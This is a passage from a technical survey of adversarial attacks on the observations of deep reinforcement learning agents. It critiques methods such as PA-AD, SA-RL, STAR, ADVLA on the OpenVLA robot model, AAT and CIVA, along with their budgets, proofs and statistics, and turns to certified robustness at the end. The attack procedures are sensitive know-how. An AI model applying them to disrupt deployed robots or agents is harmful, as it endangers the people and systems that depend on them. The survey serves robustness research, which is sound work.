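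They tried λ = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, with 250 episodes for each setting, and for each budget they plotted the result with the λ that did the most damage. The attack was effective against the undefended agent. It took 20 to 44 seconds per episode, compared with less than a second for an episode without an attack. They didn't test a version without the penalty, so the results don't establish how much it helped. They also didn't report how the attacker distributed the perturbation over the episode, so the results don't establish whether the steps that received more were the important ones. The evidence comes from a single task with two sensor readings and one control.

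### A threshold and an early stop for DQN agents

For victims with discrete actions, Kumar, Levine and Feizi replaced the penalty with a threshold λ_Q, and made use of the decision margin:

1. List the actions whose Q-value in the true state is at least λ_Q below that of the best action.
2. For each of them, run PGD until the victim chooses that action or the search runs out of steps.
3. Stop as soon as the action changes, to save budget.
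4. Use the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. If no listed action is within reach, leave the observation unchanged.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested this attack on CartPole, Freeway and two versions of Pong, with 1,000 episodes per setting. It was effective on the undefended agents. In CartPole, an agent that used its last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest. They suggest that a network with 20 inputs is more complex than one with four and therefore easier to attack. Another likely reason is that each perturbation stays in the five-observation agent's input for five decisions but counts only once toward the attack's total size.

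Stopping at the boundary reduces the size of each perturbation, but the final choice of action can increase it again. Suppose one wrong action would do 1.3 units of damage to the victim and needs a perturbation of 0.05, while another would do 1.6 and needs 0.5. The attack chooses the second whenever the remaining budget allows it, using ten times the perturbation for 23% more damage. An attacker trying to keep the average perturbation low would choose the first.

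### Changing a few pixels

The attacks so far may alter every input, but an attacker can also leave out the inputs that matter least. With the gradient (4, 4, 2, 0) and a gap of 0.3, changing only the first two inputs by 0.0375 each is enough to close the gap. Compared with changing three inputs by 0.03 each, this lowers the L1 norm from 0.09 to 0.075 but raises the L∞ norm from 0.03 to 0.0375. An attack on fewer inputs can therefore have a lower or higher average perturbation, depending on the norm.

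Qu and colleagues took this idea to the extreme with Atari agents. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's gradients, so it searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, each consisting of the positions of a few pixels and their new values. It scores each candidate by

max_{a′ ≠ a} π(a′ | s + δ) − π(a | s + δ)

where a is the action the victim prefers without the attack. A positive score means that another action has overtaken a. The algorithm keeps the best fifth of the candidates, recombines and randomly alters candidates to replace the rest, and repeats this up to a limit of 400 evaluations. It stops at the first positive score.

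They attacked agents trained with four algorithms on six games, changing between one and ten pixels in each attacked frame. In most games, four pixels were enough to ruin the agents' play almost completely. In Q*bert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0. In Breakout, the single-pixel attack cut all four agents' scores by more than half. When this attack was restricted to the frames where the DQN agent was most certain of its action, it lowered the agent's score from 224 to 13.7 by changing an average of 6 frames out of 535.

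The changed pixel may take any value from black to white, so its perturbation can be as large as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the largest possible average perturbation for this attack with the average for an FGSM attack that changes every pixel of every frame by 0.001. The first average is for an attacker who changes the pixel in one of the four stacked images.

| Average perturbation | One pixel in 6 of 535 frames | FGSM, 0.001 at every frame |
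|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.011 | 28 |
| L2 | 0.011 | 0.168 |
| L∞ | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The one-pixel attack is at least 15 times smaller in the L2 norm, but it could be 11 times larger in the L∞ norm. The Breakout result is therefore an impressive example of a low average perturbation only if the norm accounts for the number of changed pixels.

Searching for the pixel takes many queries, but neighbouring frames are similar, so Qu and colleagues tried starting the search from the perturbation that had worked on the previous attacked frame. The search then usually succeeded much faster, and sometimes the old perturbation worked unchanged. They tested this on only four frames per game.

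### Selecting a robot's sensors

A robot's sensors have more distinct roles than pixels do, so an attacker has more reason to choose among them. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot still reached the goal when they spread a perturbation evenly over all its inputs, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same budget on the inputs for the area in front of it.

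Their attack, STAR, trains a neural network to select the most important sensors in each state. The perturbation of sensor i is

δ_i = ε · m_i · sign(∂J/∂s_i)

where m_i is β for a selected sensor and 1 − β for any other, with β between 0 and 1. As in FGSM, J is a loss that measures how far the victim moves from its preferred action. The network that selects the sensors learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward, so it can take later states into account. Its training objective also penalizes randomness in the attacker's perturbations and the victim's actions.

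Because 1 − β is never zero, STAR perturbs every sensor, but it perturbs some less. If β is 0.75 and the network selects 10 of the robot's 34 sensor readings, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.7ε, compared with 5.8ε for FGSM. STAR may therefore be more efficient than a comparison at equal ε suggests.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 episodes per attack. The victims earn reward for walking fast and lose reward for using a lot of torque. The best of the other attacks was DI²-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps and randomly transforms the input before each one. The table gives the average reward per step.

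| Robot | ε | No attack | FGSM | DI²-FGSM | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 0.947 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

They report that STAR lowered the reward by 33.9% on Aliengo, compared with 28.4% for DI²-FGSM, and by 45.4% on ANYmal, compared with 38.2%. The ANYmal percentages are wrong because they use Aliengo's normal reward, 0.941, as the denominator. With ANYmal's own normal reward, the reductions are 37.4% and 31.5%, so STAR still lowers the reward more, but by about 6 percentage points instead of 7. The difference between the two attacks is about 2 standard errors on Aliengo and 4 on ANYmal, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it, at least on ANYmal.

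The reason STAR did better is less clear. Apart from random noise, all the other attacks were variants of FGSM and PGD, which are myopic. Only STAR learned from the victim's long-term reward, and any learned attack might have beaten the others. Testing whether selecting sensors helps would have required a learned attacker that doesn't select them. STAR did concentrate on the robot's body orientation and front legs, while DI²-FGSM spread its perturbations more evenly. STAR's perturbations also rose and fell in a regular rhythm, possibly that of the robot's steps.

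### Testing the theorems behind STAR

Zhang, Duan and colleagues base STAR's design on two theorems, one giving a necessary condition for a successful attack and the other a sufficient condition. They count an attack as successful if it doesn't raise the victim's expected return. Both theorems use a quantity that they call the policy divergence:

divergence = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [ μ′(a | s) − μ(a | s) ]

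Here μ and μ′ are the victim's action probabilities without and with the attack, and d(s) is the share of time the attacked victim spends in state s, with later steps discounted.

This divergence is zero for any two policies. In each state, the probabilities in μ′ and in μ each add up to 1, so the inner sum is 1 − 1 = 0. For example, if an attack changes the probabilities of three actions from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the differences are −0.6, 0 and 0.6, which sum to zero even though the attack has almost reversed the victim's preferences.

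The necessary condition is

divergence ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ) · TV

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.6 in the example. The right-hand side is never negative, so every attack meets the condition, including those that fail. The sufficient condition is

divergence ≥ κ · P_max · TV

where κ is a positive constant and P_max is the highest probability of visiting any state. Since the left-hand side is zero, an attack can meet this condition only if TV is zero, which means that it leaves the victim's policy unchanged. Such an attack counts as successful only because the definition includes attacks that have no effect.

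The proof's error is to replace each action's reward with the largest possible reward, even though the differences in probability can be negative. If the three actions in the example have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the attack lowers the expected immediate reward by 1.2, but the proof's upper bound for this loss is zero. Using absolute differences would give a valid bound, but a less interesting one, because it would show only that an attack that barely changes the victim's action probabilities can do limited damage.

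Zhang, Duan and colleagues use the theorems to argue that perturbations should be stealthy and that an attack should spread the victim's visits over more states, but the theorems as printed support neither claim. In the abstract of the journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing* in August 2025, they still claim to give "necessary and sufficient conditions". The experimental results don't depend on the proofs, so they remain the best evidence for STAR.

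### Adjusting the selection automatically

STAR needs a value for β. A related attack, AGMR, adjusts it during training. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, compare the gradient of the selected sensors, G_sel, with that of the others, G_rest, after adjusting each for the number of sensors:

β = σ( G_sel / (G_sel + G_rest) )

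Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The aim is to spread the perturbation widely early in training, before the network has learned which sensors matter, and to concentrate it later.

The formula can't concentrate the perturbation much on the selected sensors. The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so β lies between 0.5 and 0.73, although the accompanying text says it should approach 1. Even when the selected sensors have much larger gradients, the others receive at least 0.27ε each. If AGMR selects 10 of 34 sensors and β is at its maximum, the other 24 still account for almost half of the perturbation's L1 norm.

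The tests used ANYmal on three types of terrain, with ε = 0.125 and ten episodes per attack. The table gives the average reward per step, with standard deviations.

| Terrain | No attack | Best other attack | AGMR | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975 | 0.777 ± 0.197 | 0.623 ± 0.328 | 1.3 |
| Hills | 0.920 | 0.769 ± 0.207 | 0.698 ± 0.181 | 0.8 |
| Obstacles | 0.881 | 0.588 ± 0.458 | 0.486 ± 0.572 | 0.4 |

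AGMR had the lowest average on every terrain, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. On flat ground, the robot fell in four of the ten episodes under AGMR, as it did under two of the other attacks. AGMR was the only learned attack in the comparison, so these results provide even less evidence than STAR's about the value of selecting sensors.

### Attacking parts of a camera image

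More recent robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks one called OpenVLA. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but an attacker can perturb its observations in the same way.

The ADVLA attacker has access to the part of the model that processes images, but not to the language model or the part that chooses the movements, so it can't compute which perturbation would change the movement most. Instead, it uses PGD to make the internal representation of the perturbed image as different as possible from that of the true image, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

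To reduce the perturbation, the attacker can focus the attack on the parts of the image that the model attends to most. The image encoder divides the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and gives each patch an attention weight. One version of ADVLA updates only the top 10% of patches, or about 26 of the 256. Another multiplies the gradient by the attention weights, and a third updates the whole image but measures only the change in the representation of the top patches.

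Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested the attacks in simulation on 40 tasks for a robot arm, with 50 attempts at each. The L∞ limit was 4/255, and the attacker perturbed every step. The table shows how often the robot failed.

| Attack | Four PGD steps | Six PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.7% | 100% |
| Gradient weighted by attention | 92.4% | 100% |
| Top patches only | 91.4% | 100% |
| Loss on top patches | 87.5% | 99.6% |

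Without an attack, the robot failed in 23.5% of attempts, and random noise raised the failure rate only to about 25%. Attacking the top patches did as much damage as attacking the whole image, since the difference of 0.7 percentage points after four steps could easily be due to chance. Each PGD step took about 0.06 seconds, so six steps take roughly a third of a second per image.

Perturbing a tenth of the pixels instead of all of them, by the same amount per pixel, reduces the L1 norm by 90% and the L2 norm by 68%, and leaves the L∞ norm unchanged. The algorithm as printed may not achieve these reductions, because it first adds random noise to the whole image and restricts only the later updates to the chosen pixels. The noise therefore stays on the other 90%. If the noise is uniform over the permitted range, the L2 norm is only about 37% lower than that of a full perturbation. Restricting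 the noise to the same pixels would fix this.

The results after six steps also don't show how small the perturbation could have been. With a limit of 2/255, the whole-image attack caused failures in only 39% of attempts, but it also took only two PGD steps in that test. A smaller limit and a shorter search both reduce the damage, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What these attacks imply for the average

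None of the papers on these five attacks reports the average perturbation. Their settings do give upper limits on it.

| Attack | What the experiment limited or counted | Upper limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Levine and Feizi, Mountain Car | L2 budget B over 999 steps | B/31.6 (L2) |
| Qu and colleagues, Breakout | one pixel in 6 of 535 frames | 0.011 (L∞) |
| STAR, Aliengo | ε = 0.025 at every step | 0.025 (L∞) |
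| AGMR | ε = 0.125 at every step | 0.091 (L∞) |
| ADVLA | 4/255 at every step | 0.016 (L∞) |

The AGMR limit is lower than ε because β is at most 0.73. The attacks can't be ranked by these numbers, since the victims and the scales of their inputs differ. The numbers also don't show an important difference in design. STAR, AGMR and ADVLA decide where in an observation to put the perturbation, but they attack every step, and none of them reduces the largest change when a smaller one would be enough. The attacks by Kumar, Levine and Feizi vary the size from step to step. They already compute the norm of each perturbation to update the remaining budget, so reporting the average would have required only adding up those norms.

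## Does planning ahead make a fixed budget do more damage?

A myopic attacker, who considers only the victim's next action, can use the full per-state budget ε at every step and still do less damage than that budget allows, because an action that looks bad for the victim now may keep it from a worse outcome later. An attacker who plans ahead uses the same ε to steer the victim towards states where later perturbations do more harm.

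### A perturbation that helps the victim

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use a trap to illustrate the problem. A myopic attacker only keeps the victim from its best action at each step, while the strongest attacker leads the victim into the trap. Their proof uses a small decision process in which the victim first chooses either to stop for a modest reward or to continue. If it continues, it chooses between a good outcome and a bad one.

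Suppose stopping gives a reward of 2, the good outcome gives 10 and the bad one gives −10. The victim continues with probability 0.8 and then chooses the good outcome with probability 0.9. Within the budget ε, the attacker can shift the first probability by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.6.

| Attack | Probability of continuing | Probability of the good outcome | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
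| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Myopic, both steps | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.6 |
| Second step only | 0.8 | 0.3 | −2.8 |
| Planned, both steps | 1.0 | 0.3 | −4.0 |

Continuing is the victim's best action if nobody interferes, so the myopic attacker makes it less likely. But this keeps the victim from reaching the second choice, where the attacker would do more damage. Leaving the first step alone would lower both the victim's return and the average perturbation. The planning attacker instead encourages the victim to continue.

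Sun and colleagues prove that attackers don't always find the strongest attack by making the best action less likely, as Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack does, or by pushing the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value. Those Q-values leave out any attacks after the current step, which is also why the timing rules failed in Yu and colleagues' three-move game.

### The attacker's own decision process

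If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, as in learned timing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, build on a result from their 2020 paper, which shows that the attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The states are the true states s of the environment.
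- The attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the victim, chosen from the permitted set B(s).
- The reward is the negative of the victim's reward.
- The next state is s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The formula combines the victim's response to the false observation with the environment's response to the victim. The attacker chooses the perturbation itself, unlike in learned timing.

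In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. The attacker therefore has an optimal attack ν*, which satisfies

V^{π, ν*}(s) ≤ V^{π, ν}(s) for every state s and every permitted attack ν

where V is the victim's expected discounted return.

An attack is "optimal" here if it achieves the lowest return possible within B(s), so it can use far more perturbation than it needs. The result requires a victim whose actions depend only on the current observation. If the victim has a memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory.

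Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the optimal attack in a small grid, where the victim earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it steps on a trap. The attacker can show the victim any of the four neighbouring cells in place of its actual position. The victim had learned to play perfectly without a neural network, but the attacker made it step on a trap repeatedly. They give its total reward as minus infinity because the episode never ends, although with their discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return can't be lower than −10. A victim that remembered past observations earned nearly the full reward against the same attacker.

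### Learning the perturbation directly

In a small grid, an attacker can calculate the optimal attack exactly. For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it, and they put "optimal" in quotation marks. Sun and colleagues call the trained attack SA-RL.

1. The attacker's network observes the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker clips the perturbation so that no coordinate changes by more than ε.
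3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation and receives a reward r_t.
4. The attacker receives −r_t and updates its network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it has to play many practice episodes and observe the rewards. It also has to choose a number for every coordinate of the observation, which is feasible for a simulated one-legged robot with 11 coordinates but much harder for Pong with 28,224.

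### A director and an actor

In PA-AD, Sun and colleagues' own attack, a director decides how the victim's behaviour should change, and an actor finds an observation that causes the change. Only the director is trained with reinforcement learning. Against a DQN agent playing Pong, each step goes as follows.

1. The director observes the true state and picks one of the six actions as a target â.
2. The actor searches within the budget for the perturbation that makes the victim prefer the target by the widest margin:

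maximize π(â | s + δ) − max_{a ≠ â} π(a | s + δ)

3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, whether or not the actor has succeeded.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

The director now chooses among six options instead of setting 28,224 numbers. It also learns which targets the actor can reach, because failed perturbations affect the reward it receives. But the attacker needs white-box access, since the actor uses the victim's gradients.

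For a victim that chooses among actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities. If they are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the direction (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from the first action to the third. The actor then shifts them as far in that direction as ε allows, perhaps to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Finding the largest such shift exactly is hard, so the actor maximizes the size of the shift plus the cosine of the angle between the shift and the requested direction. For a robot, the director chooses target forces for the joints, and the actor brings the victim's forces as close to them as it can.

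Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, working with an actor that solves its problem exactly, produces an optimal attack for any ε. In their experiments, the actor uses a single FGSM step and the director is a trained network, so the proof does not guarantee that the resulting attacks are optimal. They acknowledge that their formulation is optimal but their solution is approximate.

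### Results on robots

Both groups attacked the same types of simulated robots with the same L∞ budgets. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The defended agents trained with SA-PPO, which penalizes changes in the policy under small perturbations. The strongest earlier attack was usually Robust Sarsa, which learns a Q-function for the victim and pushes the victim towards low-value actions.

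| Robot and ε | Victim | No attack | Best earlier attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Undefended | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| | Defended | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Undefended | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | Defended | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Undefended | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| | Defended | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
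| Ant, 0.15 | Undefended | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | Defended | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

The learned attacks did more damage in every row. Robust Sarsa made the undefended Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, while SA-RL made them run backwards, which is why their returns were negative.

The largest differences are among the defended agents. The strongest earlier attack cut the defended Walker2d agent's return by 18%, while PA-AD cut it by 77% with the same budget. A tester with only the earlier attacks would have considered this agent robust at ε = 0.05. Training against a learned attacker helped only partly. An Ant agent trained against SA-RL with the SA-PPO penalty still earned 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD.

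SA-RL sometimes did more damage than PA-AD. It did so against the undefended HalfCheetah agent and against a Hopper agent that had trained against PA-AD, which earned 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL. In each case, at least one of the two attacks must therefore have been well short of optimal. The learned attacks also benefited from more effort, since Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return over many training settings for SA-RL and Robust Sarsa. Choosing the lowest of many noisy averages exaggerates the damage slightly, but not enough to explain differences of thousands of points.

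### Results on Atari games

The Atari experiments test whether the smaller decision problem makes learning easier. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps and tested each attack over 1,000 episodes. The table shows results for five DQN agents, with L∞ budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | ε | No attack | Best myopic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
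| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL did little better than random noise, even though its formulation is also optimal. PA-AD had the lowest average score in every game, but its lead varied widely. In Seaquest, its 33-point lead over the best myopic attack is less than one standard error. Planning may matter less there, or the director may not have learned to plan well.

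In Pong, PA-AD forced the lowest possible score with a budget of only 0.0002, about a twentieth of one shade in an 8-bit image. Because PA-AD perturbs every step, its average L∞ perturbation is also 0.0002. Yu and colleagues' learned timing forced the same score with an average of at most 0.00039. In the L2 norm the two attacks are almost equal, at about 0.034 and 0.033, because Yu and colleagues changed only the newest of the four stacked images. This assumes that PA-AD's victim also takes four images of the usual size. The victims were different agents, so these figures don't establish which method is more efficient, but they suggest that planning the perturbations and choosing the right steps can each make the average very low. Neither group tried combining the two methods.

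### Planning without the victim

PA-AD's director learns while the victim is responding to the perturbations. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Qiaoben and colleagues instead start by training a deceptive policy, which controls the actions directly and learns to earn as little reward as possible. The attacker then uses targeted perturbations to make the victim imitate that policy.

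The deceptive policy can be trained without the victim, but this training ignores how far the victim can be pushed. Suppose the most damaging plan needs a wrong action in a state where the decision margin is 0.3. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't cause that action, and the steps leading up to it may have achieved nothing. PA-AD's director would learn to prefer a less damaging plan that works. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack is stronger than earlier ones at a suitable noise level. This fits the reasoning above, since making the victim imitate the deceptive policy requires a budget large enough to control the victim's actions.

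*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results. In Breakout, this two-stage attack lowered a DQN agent's score from 356 to 6.4, the lowest score among nine attacks. A PPO agent still scored 34 under the attack. The attack also did poorly on some continuous control tasks, which the paper attributes to differences between the deceptive policy and the victim's policy.

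### Moving the budget between steps

All of these attackers have a separate budget at each step, so planning can improve only the choice of perturbation. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a look-ahead attack with one budget for several consecutive steps, so planning can also determine how much of it to use at each step. This attack changes the victim's actions instead of its observations.

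At each step, the attacker simulates the steps ahead and computes a change for each. It shrinks the whole sequence to fit the remaining budget, applies only the first change, subtracts what it used from the budget and plans again. Lee and colleagues found that this attack lowered the return significantly more than a myopic attack with the same resources.

This is closer to reducing an average than anything SA-RL or PA-AD does, because the attacker can save budget for a more sensitive step. It requires a model of the environment accurate enough for the simulation. It is also only indirect evidence about attacks on observations, because an attacker who can't change actions directly may have to perturb an observation enough to change the agent's decision before the attack has any effect.

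### Using past perturbations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) introduced AAT, an attack that also takes earlier perturbations into account. It uses a transformer trained on 40,000 recorded episodes in which older attacks and random noise had perturbed a victim agent.

1. Two networks estimate the advantage A of each recorded perturbation, which is how much better it served the attacker than was typical in that situation.
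2. The formula A / (1 + λ|A|) limits extreme estimates. With λ = 1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9.
3. The transformer learns to generate perturbations from the estimated advantage and the preceding states, actions and perturbations. It looks back over 5, 10 and 20 steps separately.
4. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match.

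The researchers argue that attacks such as PA-AD are weaker because their perturbations don't depend on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues' result contradicts this for a victim without memory, because an optimal attack on such a victim needs only the current state. Using earlier perturbations could still make the attack easier to learn, and they do matter if the victim keeps altered images in its input or has a memory of its own.

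AAT has an L2 budget of 1.5 per step in Atari games, about 45 times the L2 norm of PA-AD's perturbations in Sun and colleagues' Pong test. Most attacks can ruin an undefended Pong agent's score with a budget that large. AAT reduced the scores of four such agents to between −19.9 and −21.0, but it was the strongest attack against only one of them, and FGSM was about as good. PA-AD reduced the DQN agent's score to −21 but reduced two others' scores only to about −10. That was far worse than FGSM, which suggests that PA-AD's director had not trained successfully.

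Defended agents separate the attacks more clearly. The table gives the Pong scores of DQN agents with three defences, averaged over ten runs.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | 17.9 | 16.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| Penalty on policy changes | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| Game-theoretic training | 18.0 | 16.6 | −6.2 | −9.7 |

Across these and nine other defended agents, AAT did the most damage in eight of twelve cases. The gap between FGSM and the learned attacks is too large to be chance, but planning may not explain all of it, because FGSM takes only one gradient step. Against one defended PPO agent, an attack that used the more thorough Carlini–Wagner method at selected steps lowered the score to −3.0, while FGSM left it at 18.9.

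AAT's reported lead is larger in black-box tests, where it scored −18.3 against the undefended Pong DQN agent and the next best attack scored −13.6. However, part of the black-box evidence is unusable because it matches the white-box results too closely to have come from separate experiments. In Q*bert, the printed white-box and black-box averages are identical to two decimal places for every attack and victim, as are most of those for Seaquest and Space Invaders.

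### Attacking an agent with a memory

*CIVA*, published in August 2026, attacks DreamerV3. A brief disturbance can fade from the agent's internal state, so the attacker tries to push that state in a consistent direction.

Before the attack, CIVA runs PGD on 600 frames to find perturbations that lower the victim's own estimate of its future return. It then extracts the 32 patterns that best summarize those perturbations, using singular value decomposition. During the attack, it searches only for the strength α of each pattern, instead of setting all 12,288 colour values in the image separately. It also smooths the strengths over time:

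α_t = 0.75 α_{t−1} + 0.25 α*_t

where α*_t is the result of the search for the current frame. If a pattern's strength was 4 and the search now gives 8, the attacker uses 5.

The table compares CIVA with the strongest other attack in each task. Every attack had an L∞ budget of 24/255 and began at step 200 of 1,000, so the average perturbation over all 1,000 steps was at most 0.075.

| Task | No attack | Best other attack | CIVA | Reduction: other attack | Reduction: CIVA |
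|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 952 | 731 | 704 | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 3 | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 29.7% | 29.7% |

The Pong percentages are calculated as if 0 were the lowest possible score, but scores can go down to −21. As shares of the full range, the reductions are 33% and 43%. Each average covers only five episodes, and *CIVA* doesn't report how much they varied, so the small lead on walker walk could be due to chance. In Pong, the average scores under all six attacks are whole numbers. If the five scores varied freely, an average would be a whole number about one time in five, so six whole-number averages would be very unlikely. The five episodes may have been nearly identical, in which case they give little more information than one.

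CIVA looks ahead only in a limited sense. It does not learn from the victim's actual return, and it works through the frames one by one. But the value it lowers is an estimate of long-term reward, and that seems to matter. The researchers changed one part of the attack at a time on walker walk:

| Version | Reduction in return |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 26.1% |
| Without smoothing | 26.8% |
| Free choice of every pixel, no smoothing | 12.6% |
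| 32 random patterns | 6.9% |
| Patterns and search based on predicted immediate reward | 4.8% |

Targeting long-term reward did five times as much damage as targeting immediate reward. Smoothing made the perturbations steadier but did not increase the damage. Restricting the attack to 32 patterns doubled the damage, even though an attacker who can choose every pixel could reproduce any of those patterns. A perfect search over all pixels would lower the victim's estimate at least as far, so the benefit must come from a better search or from something the estimate doesn't capture, such as similar patterns building up in the victim's memory. The unrestricted attack also left the images looking more like the originals, so it may have used less of its budget.

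The comparison is weak evidence about PA-AD, which lowered the Pong score only to 17. *CIVA* describes its version of PA-AD as a network that outputs a perturbation for every pixel, without a director and an actor. That is the design of SA-RL, which had already failed on Atari images.

### From more damage to a smaller budget

These experiments fix ε and compare the damage, but reducing the average perturbation requires doing the same damage with a smaller ε. An attack that does more damage at a given ε can usually do this. Suppose a victim normally earns 1,000, and at ε = 0.1 a myopic attack reduces its return to 800 while a planned attack reduces it to 500. As the planned attack's budget shrinks to zero, the victim's return rises back to 1,000. If it rises continuously, it reaches 800 at some budget below 0.1, so the planned attack can match the myopic attack's damage with a smaller ε.

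The argument fails if the return jumps as the budget changes. If a DQN agent's decision margin is 0.1 in every state that matters, the planned attack achieves nothing with a budget below 0.1. Real margins differ between states, so the average return probably changes fairly smoothly. A learned attacker also has to train again for each budget, and it may fail to learn with a small budget because most of its perturbations have no effect.

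Even where the argument holds, measuring the size of the saving requires comparing attacks at several values of ε. Sun and colleagues did this and report that PA-AD lowered the reward more than the other attacks over a range of budgets in various environments. An attack that does more damage at every budget in a range also needs a smaller budget to do any given amount of damage within that range. Their result is therefore the best evidence here that planning can reduce the perturbation as well as increase the harm. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks at only one ε per robot, and *CIVA* used only 24/255, on the grounds that a much smaller budget barely affected the victim.

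### Why these attackers use the whole budget

SA-RL and PA-AD reward the attacker with the negative of the victim's reward and do not penalize the size of a perturbation, so the attacker has no incentive to leave part of the budget unused. A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack with the larger budget is at least as strong.

PA-AD has a further reason to use the largest perturbation allowed. Sun and colleagues rely on a result that Dadashi and colleagues proved in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If the victim's action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, the victim's value only rises, only falls or stays the same. If moving some probability to a bad action does harm, moving more does at least as much. The director therefore only has to find the right direction, and the actor can always push as far as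 possible. The FGSM step then changes almost every pixel by exactly ε.

For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, much of this perturbation is unnecessary. PA-AD perturbs the observation even when the director's target is the action the victim would have taken anyway. An attacker could skip every perturbation that leaves the action unchanged and shrink the others to the smallest size that still causes the same change. The victim would make the same moves and earn the same return. If 60% of the perturbations were unnecessary and the rest could be halved, the average perturbation would fall to a fifth of ε. This method does not work for DreamerV3, because a perturbation that leaves the current action unchanged can still alter the agent's memory.

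Victims with continuous actions have no margin at which to stop, so the attacker needs a price on size. It could receive

−r_t − λ‖δ_t‖

at each step. The cost depends only on the true state and the observation the victim receives, so the problem is still a Markov decision process and still has an optimal attack. With PA-AD, the director would also have to choose how far the actor should push.

AAT is a partial exception among these attacks. Its training loss adds the L2 norm of the perturbation to the squared difference between the victim's action and the one the attacker wants. This favours smaller perturbations, but it balances their size against how closely a single action matches the attacker's target, regardless of how much that action reduces the victim's return.

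## How much perturbation can an agent be guaranteed to withstand?

PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's Pong score to −21 with an average L∞ perturbation of 0.0002, but a better attack might need only a tenth as much. Attacks give only upper limits on b*(g), the smallest average perturbation that lowers the return to g, and a lower limit requires a certificate. If a certificate proves that the return stays above g under every attack with an average of up to b_cert, and some attack reaches g with an average of b_attack, then

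b_cert ≤ b*(g) ≤ b_attack

provided that both results concern the same victim and the same norm.

### Certifying each action

The simplest certificates cover one action at a time. Each gives a lower bound on the decision margin, which guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size, called the certified radius, can change the victim's action.

Sun, Gao and Weng certify actions by letting the victim vote. The victim makes many copies of its observation, adds separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that its network prefers most often. If the network prefers the winning action for a share q₁ of the copies and the runner-up for a share q₂, the certified radius in the L2 norm is

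R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

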